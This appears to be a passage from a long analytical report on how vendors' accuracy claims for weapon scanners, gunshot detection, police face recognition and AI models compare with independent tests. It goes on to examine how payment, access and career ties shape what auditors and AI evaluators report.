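Evolv also argued that a public list of the weapons its scanner misses would help attackers, and it offered the private version of the report to buyers who signed a confidentiality agreement. That is a good reason not to publish which knives got through, but a much weaker one for withholding the fact that knives did badly as a group, especially while Evolv was advertising the average. The evaluators had recommended full transparency towards potential customers. Evolv did not dispute the private report's conclusions when BBC News asked about them.

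The private figures also need caution. NCS4 says its exercises lack the controls needed for validation. That undercuts Evolv's use of the word, but it also applies to the figures critics prefer. If the scanner found 14 of 24 large knives, its long-run detection rate for them could plausibly be from about 40% to 75%. IPVM reports a 53% detection rate for knives. That cannot be a share of 24 walk-throughs, so it must come from a different calculation or different trials. The rate also depends heavily on which knives the testers brought, because the scanner never detected some of them.

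The pistol result is uncertain in the same way. IPVM reported a 92% detection rate and 10TV reported two misses, which is consistent with 22 detections in 24 attempts. With so few trials, the scanner's true miss rate for this type of pistol could be nearly one in four. An evaluator noted that the scanner had detected the pistol every time until the testers made the conditions harder.

### Utica, Dorchester County and the New York subway

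Later evidence came from schools. The school board in Utica, New York, bought Evolv scanners for 13 schools in 2022. On 31 October that year, a student carried a knife through one at Proctor High School and stabbed another student. The FTC said the knife was seven inches long, while BBC News' *AI scanner used in hundreds of US schools misses knives* gave its length as more than nine. One figure may be for the blade and the other for the whole knife.

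The district investigated and concluded that the scanner "was not designed to detect knives". It replaced the scanners at Proctor with ten metal detectors but kept the scanners in the other 12 schools because it could not afford to remove them. Staff later found three more knives in those schools, each because someone had reported it. The injured student sued Evolv, alleging that the company had misrepresented its product (Louisville Public Media, *N.Y. student sues company that makes JCPS’ new weapons detectors*, 2023).

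Accounts differ on when the district raised the scanner's sensitivity. According to the FTC, officials did so after the stabbing, and the false alarm rate went to 50%. The Intercept reported that they had already raised it to the highest setting earlier that month, after a police officer walked through twice with his service revolver without setting off an alarm. The scanner then flagged a seven-year-old's lunch box as a bomb. If the Intercept's account is right, the scanner missed the knife at its most sensitive setting, which is worse for Evolv than the FTC's account. Both could be true if the district changed the settings twice.

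In 2023 Evolv introduced an even more sensitive setting to catch more knives. According to the FTC, the company warned that the setting would still miss some knives, cause more false alarms and possibly require more staff. Evolv also advised schools to add conveyor belts so that pupils could hand over harmless items separately. That advice is hard to reconcile with advertising that promised fast entry, few false alarms and 70% lower labour costs than metal detectors.

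The fullest alarm data come from Dorchester County, Maryland. For *Schools Stick With Evolv After FTC Action*, Cera and Koppelman obtained records of 145,460 scans over seven months. The scanners flagged 33,515 possible threats, and staff verified 123 weapons. About 23% of scans set off a false alarm, and about one alarm in 272 was real. The records cannot show how many weapons got through.

New York City police got a much lower false alarm rate when they tried the scanners at 20 subway stations for 30 days in the summer of 2024. In a four-sentence statement, they reported 2,749 scans, 118 false alarms (4.29%), 12 knives and no guns, according to ABC News' *AI-powered weapons scanners used in NYC subway found zero guns*. The rate may be lower because subway riders don't carry ring binders, or because the police used a less sensitive setting, which can't be determined from the figures. The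 police also left out how long each search took, how many officers it needed and how many riders refused. They would not say whether the 12 knives were illegal.

The pilot found no guns, but that is almost no evidence about whether the scanner detects them. If one rider in 5,000 carried a gun, even a perfect scanner would have a 58% chance of finding none in 2,749 scans, and armed riders could also refuse the search. The Legal Aid Society called the pilot "objectively a failure", partly because it found no guns.

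### The FTC's order and the customers who stayed

The FTC filed its complaint in November 2024, after a 5-0 vote. It alleged that Evolv had made false or unsupported claims about detecting weapons, ignoring harmless objects, speed and labour costs. A judge signed the agreed order on 5 December. No court tested the allegations, and the order records that Evolv neither admits nor denies them.

The terms in the FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024) allow Evolv to make claims about accuracy and false alarms if they are not misleading and it has competent and reliable evidence for them when it makes them. The digital rights group EFF overstated the order when it asked what the company had left to sell if it could no longer talk about either. The evidence has to come from qualified people who tested objectively, using methods that their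 profession accepts. Evolv's own engineers could in principle meet that standard, so the order does not require independent testing.

The order also let some schools cancel contracts signed between April 2022 and June 2023. It excluded schools that had run a pilot of at least 30 days, bought 15 or more scanners, or deployed additional ones more than 45 days after their first. Commissioner Melissa Holyoak objected that the cancellation right rewrote existing contracts, while Commissioner Andrew Ferguson accepted it as an injunction but thought the legal question was close.

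The exclusion for pilots seems fair for false alarms, but it is harder to defend for missed weapons, which a 30-day pilot seldom reveals.

The FTC's case against Evolv was about advertising, and the FTC did not ask anyone to switch a scanner off. Evolv said that the FTC "did not challenge the fundamental effectiveness of our technology", according to BBC News' *US regulator says AI scanner 'deceived' users after BBC story*. But the FTC's complaint alleged that the scanners had missed weapons in schools. Evolv had also wrongly claimed that the UK government had tested and approved its technology, according to the same article.

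Most of Evolv's customers stayed. The company estimated that schools with a right to cancel provided only about 4% of its recurring revenue, and Cera and Koppelman found little sign that many would leave. Their publisher's investment fund held Evolv shares, so it stood to gain from good news about the company. But some of the customers they quote had tested the scanners themselves. The security director of a school district in Madera, California, had police officers walk through with "every weapon imaginable", and said that only some small knives could get past the lower settings. Rio Rancho's schools in New Mexico said they routinely tested their scanners and that the results exceeded their expectations.

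Neither district reported the number of trials, and a perfect score in a small test proves little. The tests are still better evidence than customer loyalty, which may only mean that a district can't afford to switch, as in Utica.

Other districts cite falling weapon counts. Prince William County recorded 72% fewer weapons other than firearms in its first school year with the scanners. Pupils may well have left more knives at home, since a useless scanner would not by itself reduce the number that teachers find. But staff who trust a scanner may also search less, and one year's change in a small number of incidents is weak evidence.

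Evolv (2026) reported more than 1,200 customers and a 40% rise in revenue in 2025, to $145.9 million. It added another 70 customers in the second quarter of 2026, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Evolv Expands Weapons Detection Footprint as Customers Embrace Broader Security Platform* (2026). KLIF's *Gun Found At McKinney High* (2026) reports that an Evolv scanner detected a gun at a Texas school in November 2026.

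Evolv lists further outside evaluations by the Transportation Security Administration, a Department of Homeland Security laboratory (2025) and the National Safe Skies Alliance (2024), along with a test it commissioned from Metrix NDT, but its page gives no results. Authorised organisations can request the Homeland Security laboratory and Safe Skies reports, and customers can see the Metrix report under a confidentiality agreement. Public debate is therefore still about a few dozen walk-throughs from 2021, though Evolv has since updated its software. The newer tests may have gone very well, and a school about to buy scanners should try to get the reports.

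Evolv's *Form 10-K*, its annual report for 2025, argues that the industry relies on outdated standards that test detection in isolation from the rest of the screening process. Supporters of operator testing would agree that the whole process matters. But if the scanner misses a knife, good guards and short queues cannot make up for it unless the guards also search people the scanner has cleared.

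### What counts as a false gunshot alert

ShotSpotter uses microphones on roofs and lampposts to detect gunfire. Software and human reviewers then decide whether to alert the police. SoundThinking, the company that sells it, claims 97% accuracy and a 0.5% false positive rate across all its customers. A MacArthur Justice Center analysis, cited by The Intercept, found that 89% of alerts in Chicago from 2019 to 2021 led police to no gun-related crime.

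New York City's Comptroller, who audits the city's agencies, published figures in June 2024 that help to explain the difference. The auditors looked at what police officers found when they responded to alerts. Between 8% and 20% of alerts in the months they sampled led to confirmed shootings. The figures for June 2023 were:

| What police concluded | Alerts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed shooting | 122 | 13% |
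| Unconfirmed (no evidence either way) | 771 | 82% |
| Unfounded | 47 | 5% |
| Total | 940 | 100% |

SoundThinking's figure relies on its customers to report mistakes, so an alert counts as correct if officers arrive, find nothing and don't complain. The auditors counted only the shootings that police confirmed. Nearly all the difference between the two figures therefore comes from the 771 alerts in the middle row. Between 13% and 95% of that month's alerts were correct, depending on how many of those 771 were real gunfire.

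An alert that police can't confirm may be either real gunfire or a false alarm. Gunfire can go unconfirmed because revolvers don't eject cartridge cases, people pick cases up, and a bullet fired into the air at night may leave no trace that an officer can find with a torch. Officers who can't tell whether an alert was wrong have little reason to report it as a possible mistake. Even if every unconfirmed alert was real gunfire, the police still classed 47 alerts, or 5%, as unfounded, which is ten times the company's general error rate. However, one month in one city could be unusual, and the police may use "unfounded" more loosely than the company defines an error.

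The auditors did uphold one of the company's claims, finding that ShotSpotter met the 90% accuracy target in its contract in nearly every borough. But they objected that the target measured the wrong thing, since it did not count unconfirmed alerts against the company. SoundThinking answered that the auditors had mistaken a lack of evidence for a lack of gunfire. The police renewed the contract later that year.

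More of the same records will not settle this, because none of them show whether a gun was actually fired. Without telling the reviewers, police could fire blanks at known times and places, set off fireworks at others, and count the alerts. They would then know how often the system misses gunshots and how often it mistakes fireworks for gunshots in the places they tested. For ordinary nights, independent listeners could judge a random sample of the recordings without knowing what the company had decided.

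### Face recognition and the choice of threshold

In Britain, vendors' claims have mattered less than police assurances that facial recognition software treats everyone alike. NEC, the Japanese company that supplied London's Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police, had ranked well in NIST's tests on stored photographs. The two forces then asked the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), Britain's measurement institute, to test the software in the street.

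For its 2023 report, NPL had about 400 volunteers walk past police cameras during real deployments. At a threshold of 0.6, the software recognised 89% of the volunteers on its watchlist, the set of faces it was searching for. It wrongly matched about 1 passer-by in 6,000 when the watchlist held 10,000 people. With 1,000 people, the rate fell to about 1 in 60,000, because the software compared each passer-by with a tenth as many faces.

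NPL found no statistically significant difference between ethnic groups in false matches at thresholds of 0.6 or above. At lower thresholds, the software wrongly matched Black people more often. The police could therefore say the independent test supported them, provided they used the higher thresholds.

Pete Fussey, a criminologist who has studied police use of the technology, objected that the finding rested on only seven false matches. His objection is strong, because failing to find a bias among so few false matches is not good evidence that there is none. If a third of the people tested belonged to a group with twice everyone else's false match rate, a standard significance test based on seven false matches would detect the difference less than one time in four.

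The Metropolitan Police have since gathered far more data. In the year to September 2025, their cameras scanned about 3.1 million faces and produced about 2,000 alerts, of which ten were false. This false match rate is much lower than the one NPL measured at a threshold of 0.6, probably in part because the force now uses a higher threshold. The force cannot tell from these figures how many wanted people walked past unrecognised.

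Eight of the ten false alerts involved Black people. Even if 40% of the passers-by had been Black, eight or more would happen by chance in only about one in 80 such samples. But the software may not be the cause. If the watchlist contained mostly Black faces, Black passers-by would have been more likely to be falsely matched even if the software were equally accurate for all races. The force would need to publish the racial make-up of the watchlist and the crowd to show whether this was the reason.

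NPL's later tests of a different product, made by the German company Cognitec, were much less favourable for the police. Forces also identify people in still images by searching custody photographs in the Police National Database, and they used Cognitec's software for this. The Home Office published NPL's results in December 2025. At a lower threshold, the false positive rate was 0.04% for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. For Black women it was 9.9%.

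Police chiefs had known of the problem for more than a year. They had ordered forces to use a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the difference, but reversed the order after forces complained that the share of searches producing a possible match had fallen from 56% to 14%. The police understood the independent laboratory's result but chose more possible matches over a smaller difference. The Home Office said it had bought a replacement algorithm in which NPL found no significant bias at suitable settings, and planned to try it in operational use in 2026.

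Testing has not slowed the technology's spread much. In January 2026 the government announced an increase from 10 to 50 vans with live face recognition. In March it emerged that Essex Police had paused its own cameras after researchers at the University of Cambridge tested them with volunteers. The cameras' software was significantly more likely to recognise Black people on the watchlist. These matches were correct, so comparing only false matches would not have revealed the difference.

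### Anthropic's claims about finding software flaws

In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to its model Claude Mythos Preview because, it said, the model was so good at hacking. The company claimed that Mythos had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave the model to selected organisations so that they could repair their software first. Sceptics suspected a marketing stunt, since calling a product too dangerous to sell can be effective advertising.

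Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, reviewed the public evidence that June in "Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?". It distinguished finding a flaw (noticing that code is unsafe) from exploiting it (writing an attack that works), which the publicity had treated as one skill. Epoch found a real jump in exploitation, about seven months ahead of the previous trend, but considered the practical gain in finding flaws unclear.

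Epoch's outside review upheld the more alarming half of Anthropic's claim. It carries less weight than a fresh test would because it relied on published evidence, some of which came from Anthropic. But Epoch had no obvious reason to favor the company, and its mixed verdict is more believable than either the publicity or the suspicion that it was a stunt.

In November the security company VulnCheck checked how many of the flaws had been fixed. According to Infosecurity Magazine, it counted 217 marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers, so only about 4% of the total had been fixed.

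That is a fair criticism of a programme meant to make software safer, but it is little evidence of whether the model was right. Many maintainers are volunteers, and a sudden pile of reports takes them months to work through. A reported flaw that hasn't been fixed may be real, trivial or imaginary. Independent experts could check a random sample of 200 unfixed reports. If 180 were real, the bottleneck would be repair, but if only 60 were, Anthropic would have been wasting a lot of volunteers' time.

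### How often do the results hold up?

These cases became well known because something went wrong or somebody made a spectacular claim. Systems that perform as advertised rarely make the news. The cases therefore show that developers' and outsiders' results sometimes differ widely, but they can't show how often this happens.

Success stories have the same defect. Carder (2026), in *Can AI Technology Really Stop School Violence Before It Happens?*, describes one district where an AI system identified six real firearms and another where a similar system mistook a bag of chips for a weapon and brought in the police. These cases show what can happen, but a buyer would need results from the other districts using such systems to know what usually happens. In TechSpot's *Pennsylvania high school disables AI weapons detector* (2026), the school that switched off its detector had agreed to help train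 it, so that failure is a poor guide to how finished products perform. In research on language-model safeguards, outsiders have also reported weaker results than a defence's developers did, and there are similar doubts about which cases get published.

In a systematic comparison, the organisers would list all the products on the market in one category, such as walk-through weapon scanners, and choose some at random. Before any testing, each developer would put its claims in writing, including the threshold and the weapons they cover. The organisers would publish every result and name the companies that refused to take part.

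Each product should go through several tests, because a single outside figure can't show why it differs from the developer's. Suppose a developer reports a detection rate of 95%. An outside laboratory reruns the same test and gets 94%, then tries new weapons and gets 85%. Detection falls to 70% in covert trials at schools. The developer reported its own test accurately, and most of the gap comes from unfamiliar weapons and conditions at the schools. If the rerun had produced 75%, buyers would have good reason to distrust the developer's testing.

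Such a study could be useful with only 40 randomly chosen products. If 12 of them fell at least ten percentage points short of their claims when tested on new weapons, the share for the whole market would probably lie between about 18% and 45%. A school district would learn much more from that range, wide as it is, than from another decade of stories about Evolv.

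## How money and careers shape what testers report

A laboratory that reports an unusually high detection rate may have tested with weapons that are easy to detect, or it may want the developer's next contract. Buyers can't know a laboratory's motives, but they can often find out who chose it, who pays it and where its staff hope to work next.

### When hiding a fault pays

Suppose a laboratory finds that a weapon scanner misses most small knives. If it reports the fault, the developer may take future work elsewhere. If it hides the fault, somebody may find out, and the laboratory could lose its accreditation or its other customers. In the simplest model, hiding the fault pays when:

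future business at risk > chance of being caught × penalty

Suppose a laboratory expects another $300,000 of work from the developer if it hides a fault, and exposure would cost it $2 million. With a 5% chance of being caught, the expected penalty is $100,000, so hiding the fault is profitable. It becomes unprofitable once the chance rises above 15%. A regulator that thoroughly rechecked one test in five would raise the expected penalty to $400,000. Alternatively, the regulator could choose the laboratory, so that the developer had no future business to withhold.

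Few testers do this arithmetic, and most would be offended by it, but the model can still describe a market of honest people. If developers choose their own laboratories, lenient laboratories will take customers from strict ones and may do most of the testing after some years, even if nobody lies. A tester can also help a customer by skipping the most awkward test or accepting softer wording, such as the "may" that Evolv's staff substituted for "will" in the draft NCS4 report.

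### The Gujarat audit experiment

Some of the best evidence on testers' incentives comes from factory pollution in India. In *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) describe a two-year experiment they ran with the environmental regulator in the state of Gujarat. Since 1996, plants there with high pollution potential have had to submit a yearly audit. An auditor visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the plant's air and water, and sends the results to the plant and the regulator.

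The plants chose and paid their auditors. Auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for false reports. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements.

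The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. The researchers put about half of them, chosen at random, under a reformed system. Each reform changed at least one term in the model:

| Reform | Effect on the auditor's incentives |
|---|---|
| The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random | A plant could no longer reward leniency with more work, so less future business was at risk |
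| A central pool paid a flat fee, 45,000 rupees in the first year | The fee didn't depend on the findings and covered real measurements. Auditors also had more to lose if the regulator removed them |
| Engineering colleges repeated 20% of the readings in unannounced visits | The chance of being caught rose |
| In the second year, fees ranged from 35,000 rupees for the least accurate quarter of auditors to 52,500 for the most accurate half | Inaccurate readings carried a direct penalty |

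The colleges also rechecked some plants under the old system, without warning the auditors that rechecks were possible. In that group, auditors falsely reported readings below the legal limit in 29% of audits, often just below it. The reforms cut such false reports by 80%, or 23 percentage points.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more truthfully at the plants in the reformed one. This suggests that the reforms changed auditors' behaviour rather than merely attracting more honest auditors. The plants in the reformed system also cut their pollution, which was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the other plants about six months after the last audits. The reductions were concentrated at the dirtiest plants, which risked the harshest penalties.

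Psychologists had argued that auditors who are deeply involved in a client's interests cannot stay impartial even if they try. But the Gujarat auditors' bias fell quickly once the incentives changed, so at least there it was not a fixed part of the job.

Duflo and colleagues tested the reforms as one package, so they can't say how much each contributed, though they have some non-experimental evidence that paying for accuracy helped by itself. They also expect the reforms to depend on one another. Rechecks would do less good if plants could still hire auditors with a reputation for leniency, and a higher fee would do less if a plant could safely bribe the auditor on top of it. They warn that the results may not apply to other industries or countries.

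Two other differences matter for AI. The experiment did not test whether companies can be made to pay into a central pool, because the pool's money was raised for the study. And competent evaluators can honestly disagree about whether an AI company's safeguards are adequate, while two technicians with the same equipment should get similar readings from the same chimney.

### What happened with credit ratings

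Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their securities. A bank that failed to get the top rating from one agency could go to another, as *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* recounts. Investors relied on those ratings until the housing market collapsed.

Duflo and colleagues cite two studies that tested whether money affects ratings. Griffin and Tang (2011) compared two teams within one agency. The internal surveillance team judged complex bundles of debt more accurately than the business-oriented ratings team, and the gap between the two teams' judgments predicted later downgrades. Strobl and Xia (2011) compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the company-paid agency plausibly had more business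 at stake, as the model would predict. Neither study was an experiment, so something else about the companies with the most business to offer might explain part of the difference.

For weapon scanners, the equivalent of an investor-paid credit rating agency would be a laboratory paid by school districts. Districts still deciding what to buy would want to know if the scanners missed knives, but those that had already installed scanners might be less keen to find out.

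### Who pays AI evaluators and who lets them in

Evaluators of frontier models often avoid direct fees from developers. Transluce, for example, takes no payment for its OpenAI pilot. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. But payment and help can be hard to distinguish. METR says that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have given it access and tokens (in effect, use of their models), which it uses for evaluations, research and engineering.

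Testing AI security is expensive. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) describes an evaluator who wanted to test whether models can exploit unpublished software flaws. Information about a single flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and he would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. Charities fund much outside evaluation, but a proposal published by Tech Policy Press describes their support as unpredictable and too small to sustain the field.

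Consulting firms have more money than small non-profit evaluators, but also more business to lose. Anthropic has brought in Accenture as an evaluator alongside METR and the biosecurity group SecureBio. The open letter on embedded evaluators says they should have no other significant commercial business with the developer. A large consultancy will find that harder to promise than a small non-profit.

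Control over access gives developers influence even over evaluators who take no money. An embedded evaluator that loses its access has little left to report on. Lost Coast Outpost's *‘Evaluators’ Are Supposed to Keep AI From Killing Us All. No Pressure* (2026), a story first published by CalMatters, quotes the California legislator Rebecca Bauer-Kahan describing what evaluators tell her: "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in." The remark is second-hand, and Bauer-Kahan backed the state's new laws on AI auditors, so she is not a neutral source. Still, it is what the model predicts, with access in place of business.

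In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answers with an unqualified no, partly because Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. That conclusion seems too strong. Anthropic has publicly announced METR's access and said METR will publish its results, so expelling METR after a critical report would embarrass the company. But a company can punish an evaluator less visibly, for example by answering questions slowly or offering a narrower project next time. Charnock and colleagues recommend agreeing on access rights before a review begins, so that a developer can't restrict them once evaluators find something worrying.

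Evaluators may also have reasons to exaggerate danger, which the simple model leaves out. Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that some have been criticized for close ties to effective altruism, a movement whose donors fund much of the work on catastrophic risks from AI. An evaluator that relies on those donors might gain from an alarming result. Pressure from donors and pressure from developers do not necessarily cancel out, because a report could please both groups by describing a model as frighteningly capable and the company's precautions as sound.

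### Former colleagues and future employers

Many people who evaluate frontier models used to work for the companies that build them. Miles Brundage, who heads AVERI, led the policy research and AGI readiness teams at OpenAI, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). Such career moves are hard to avoid because most expertise in frontier AI safety is inside the developers, a point accepted even in an argument for independent verification published in Fortune (2026).

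Former employees know which records to ask for and which assurances to doubt. They may be lenient with old friends, though some left after disagreements and may be harsher than a stranger. Past employment also carries less weight in the model than future employment, because someone who has left a company and sold their shares has little more to gain from it, while someone who hopes to join next year could miss out on a good salary.

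Social ties are harder to measure. METR disclosed, in a passage that Gyges quotes, that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people they were auditing would generally be considered to have a conflict of interest. METR deserves credit for the disclosure, but readers cannot tell how much these ties affect its reports.

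### The AEF-1 standard and its critics

In December 2025, the AI Evaluator Forum published AEF-1, a standard for independent evaluations that covers independence, access and transparency and includes a checklist for evaluators to complete. Evaluators largely wrote the standard they are meant to follow. According to its *Governance* page, Transluce founded and chairs the Forum, and METR (2025) reported that its own staff contributed to the standard.

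The developer must not have organisational or financial control over the evaluator. The evaluator must disclose potential conflicts of interest, including any stake that a competitor of the developer holds in it. It must also say whether anyone working on the evaluation also works for the developer or a direct competitor. People should not take part in the evaluation if they or their immediate family members directly hold shares in the developer.

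The researcher Joe Bak-Coleman has criticized both the Forum and its standard. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (28 November 2026), he argued that billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities that fund the evaluators, while staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. He asked how people would feel about a similar arrangement in the oil or tobacco industry. The connections he describes do not show that anyone softened a finding. But he is right that appearances matter, since outside testing is much less useful if the public doesn't believe the testers.

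The only response he reports is that people involved in the project directed him to AEF-1. He read it and published a second critique on 3 December. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, makes five main objections:

- The employment question covers only current jobs, so it misses recent employment, past consulting and pending job offers. The scientific journal *PNAS* asks its authors about the previous 48 months.
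- The rule against financial control applies to the developer under evaluation but not to its competitors. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, and Goodfire is now assessing OpenAI. AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose the stake if Anthropic still holds it, but would not bar the arrangement.
- The rules on family leave gaps. An evaluator could give shares to a sister, for instance, without any specific question on the checklist catching it.
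- Nothing in the standard stops a developer from using future access to influence a current evaluation.
- Donors to an evaluator may hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

His most striking example of the first gap is a METR assessment of Anthropic from November 2026. One of the evaluators was discussing a job with Anthropic, yet the checklist entry stating that nobody was working for both organisations was true. The public knows about the talks because METR disclosed them, which the checklist did not require. The assessment also seems to be the one that alarmed people about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's work, which would make it unlikely to please a future employer.

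Even so, this gap is the easiest to close and probably the most important. Job talks are a current incentive, and asking about them would add one line to the form. Asking about jobs and consulting in the past four years would add another. The objection about donors is harder to satisfy because a charity may not know everything its donors own. A form can disclose that a developer might withdraw access, but the evaluator would still depend on that access.

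### Pressure inside the developer

A developer's own testers face similar incentives, but they risk their careers rather than a contract. Suppose an engineer finds a week before launch that a scanner misses small knives, and fixing it would take two months. The sales team has promised customers a date, the engineer's manager gets a bonus for meeting it, and many colleagues own shares in the company. Speaking up would hurt the engineer immediately, while the flaw might not come to light for years, if ever.

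The fault can disappear from the test report without the engineer concealing anything. The team could change the requirement from "knives" to "large knives", or agree to fix the fault in the next version, and the report would still be accurate.

Launch dates also limit what outside testers can check. OpenAI says it has supported independent evaluations of early versions of its models since GPT-4. Early testing gives evaluators more time, but the company may change the safeguards afterwards. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute could not properly test whether the final safeguards on GPT-5.5 worked. OpenAI said its own external testing campaigns had confirmed that the launch version blocked all the serious cyber attacks they had verified. That may well be true, but the public had to rely on the company's own account.

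Developers have reasons to find faults too. A fault is usually cheaper to fix before customers have the product, and good engineers take pride in catching one. Whether developers act on these reasons depends partly on the test team's standing. If its head reports to the person responsible for the launch, a bad result is an obstacle to the boss's plans. A team that reports to the chief executive and can stop a release is in a stronger position. Paying testers for each fault they find may produce a long list of trivial ones. To judge the team's standing, a buyer could ask when it last delayed a product.

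### What operators stand to lose

An operator has no customer to please, and its own pupils or passengers are at risk if a scanner misses a weapon. These are good reasons to test honestly, but they are strongest before the purchase. Once a school district has spent $500,000 on scanners, a bad result means it must ask for more money, explain the waste, or keep using equipment that staff know is poor, as Utica did.

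Fear of lawsuits can also discourage testing. If a school runs 60 covert trials and its system misses 15 weapons, the school has a written record of the fault. If it does nothing and a pupil is then hurt, a lawyer will ask why it didn't act. A head teacher might conclude that it is safer not to know, which is bad for pupils because the school can't fix a fault it hasn't found.

Operators also want to reassure the public. Parents who see a scanner at the gate feel that the school has done something, and publishing its detection rate could undermine that feeling. Publication could also help an attacker, so operators have a legitimate reason for secrecy that serves their own interests too. A school could keep the details from attackers without hiding poor performance by giving its board the full results and telling parents only whether the system met criteria the school had set before the trials.

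Operators sometimes don't even report that they use a system. Khari Johnson of CalMatters reported that California officials had found six high-risk automated systems in use, a year after reporting none. CalMatters' *California Admits Using High-Risk AI* adds that the law requiring the annual report does not cover the courts or the University of California. The agencies may have misunderstood the definition of "high-risk" rather than hidden anything, but the earlier report would still have misled anyone who relied on it.

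Requiring operators to arrange outside audits may not help much if the rules are too narrow. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* cites a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools, and says the law's scope seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour meaningfully.

School districts could borrow from Gujarat by testing one another. If ten districts each sent staff to run covert trials in another, none would be judging its own purchase. Drawing the assignments by lot each year would be safer than pairing districts, because two districts that test each other can agree to be lenient.

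### Choosing and paying the tester

Illinois will require outside audits of the largest frontier developers from 2028, but the developers will commission the audits themselves, according to MINT Research. This resembles Gujarat's old system. A developer could choose a strict auditor but would have an incentive not to.

Random assignment removes that choice, but few outsiders have the skills to evaluate frontier AI. If only three teams can competently test safeguards against biological weapons, each will meet the same developers repeatedly. Random assignment also works badly with embedded evaluation, because an evaluator may need months to understand an AI company, whereas a Gujarat auditor needed a day per visit. One compromise would be to draw an evaluator by lot for a single three-year term that the developer could not shorten or renew. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* similarly recommends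 written access terms lasting several years.

Randomly assigning laboratories is much easier for weapon scanners, because any competent laboratory can learn to test one in a few weeks. A regulator or a large group of buyers would need to require developers to accept the laboratory they were assigned.

Assigning an evaluator to a developer achieves less if the developer still controls the evaluator's fee. *Key Institutional Considerations* proposes a compulsory fund that would collect fees from companies, assign qualified evaluators and pay them. Neither the companies nor the evaluators would help govern the fund. Charging fees on a sliding scale would limit the burden on small firms. American law already requires public companies to pay for the board that oversees their auditors, and drug companies to pay fees towards the government's review of their products.

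A voluntary fund would be quicker to set up but weaker. The proposal in Tech Policy Press would have the Frontier Model Forum start one with money from its founding members. Those members are among the companies that need testing, and they could let the fund run down after a bad year. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions on users' posts, has a similar problem. Meta put $130 million into a separate trust for it, but the board still depends on Meta for further payments. Even a compulsory fund would leave developers in control of testers' access unless the law covered that too.

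### Rechecks, disclosure and limits on job moves

Rechecks may be the most useful reform to copy, because they guard against careless testers as well as dishonest ones. If a full test of a scanner costs $100,000, repeating one test in five adds an average of about $20,000 per test. For frontier models, the main obstacle is access, because a second team would need the same model version, records and permissions. Developers would have to preserve old versions and let more people see confidential information.

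The second team also needs to be independent of the first. In Gujarat, the colleges that rechecked the audits did not themselves audit any plants in the experiment. Two AI evaluators may share donors, friends and an office building, and may prefer not to embarrass each other.

A cheaper check is to plant a fault. A regulator could have a sensor weakened in one of every ten scanners sent to a laboratory, or one safeguard switched off in a chatbot, and see whether the tester reports it. *Key Institutional Considerations* suggests hiding simulated cases in evaluators' routine work for a similar reason. The developer would have to cooperate without tipping off the tester, which may be too much to expect. A tester that passes has shown only that it can find that kind of fault, and it might not report a subtler one.

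Disclosing conflicts of interest takes almost no effort, and evaluators should do more of it. But disclosure doesn't change who pays or who grants access, and readers still have to guess how much a conflict matters. A school board that learns a laboratory earns 30% of its income from the scanner's maker can't tell how far to discount the reported detection rate. Disclosure is most useful when somebody can act on it, for example by sending a different evaluator. Forum AI's *How We Pick the Right Experts to Evaluate AI* argues that named experts with public reputations are harder to pressure. That is plausible, since they have more to lose, but Forum AI supplies such experts and so has an interest in making the claim.

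Limits on job moves could do more harm than good if they are too strict. A ban on evaluators who have worked for a developer in the past four years would exclude many of the people best able to find faults. Barring evaluators from joining developers afterwards would make evaluation a less attractive career, in a field that already has too few people. It would do less harm to make people who led an assessment of a developer wait six months or a year before joining it, especially if the evaluator's employer or a central fund paid them in the meantime. At the very least, anyone who starts talking to a developer about a job should tell their employer that day and stop working on the evaluation of that developer.

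## Who is legally answerable for checking a system

Rules on fees and job moves can make testers more honest, but they don't settle who has to arrange a test. The best-known court ruling on that question is *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020). South Wales Police used live face recognition on about 50 occasions between May 2017 and April 2019. Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, believed the cameras had scanned him twice in Cardiff, and he sued. He lost in 2019 but won in the Court of Appeal the following year.

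### South Wales Police and the duty to check for bias

Under section 149 of the Equality Act 2010, British public bodies must consider how their policies may affect people of different races and sexes, among other groups. They can't delegate this duty to a contractor. In R (Bridges) v South Wales Police (2020), a case about live facial recognition, the Court of Appeal held that the force had not done all it reasonably could to meet the duty. The force had never tried to satisfy itself, "either directly or by way of independent verification", that the software was free of unacceptable bias.

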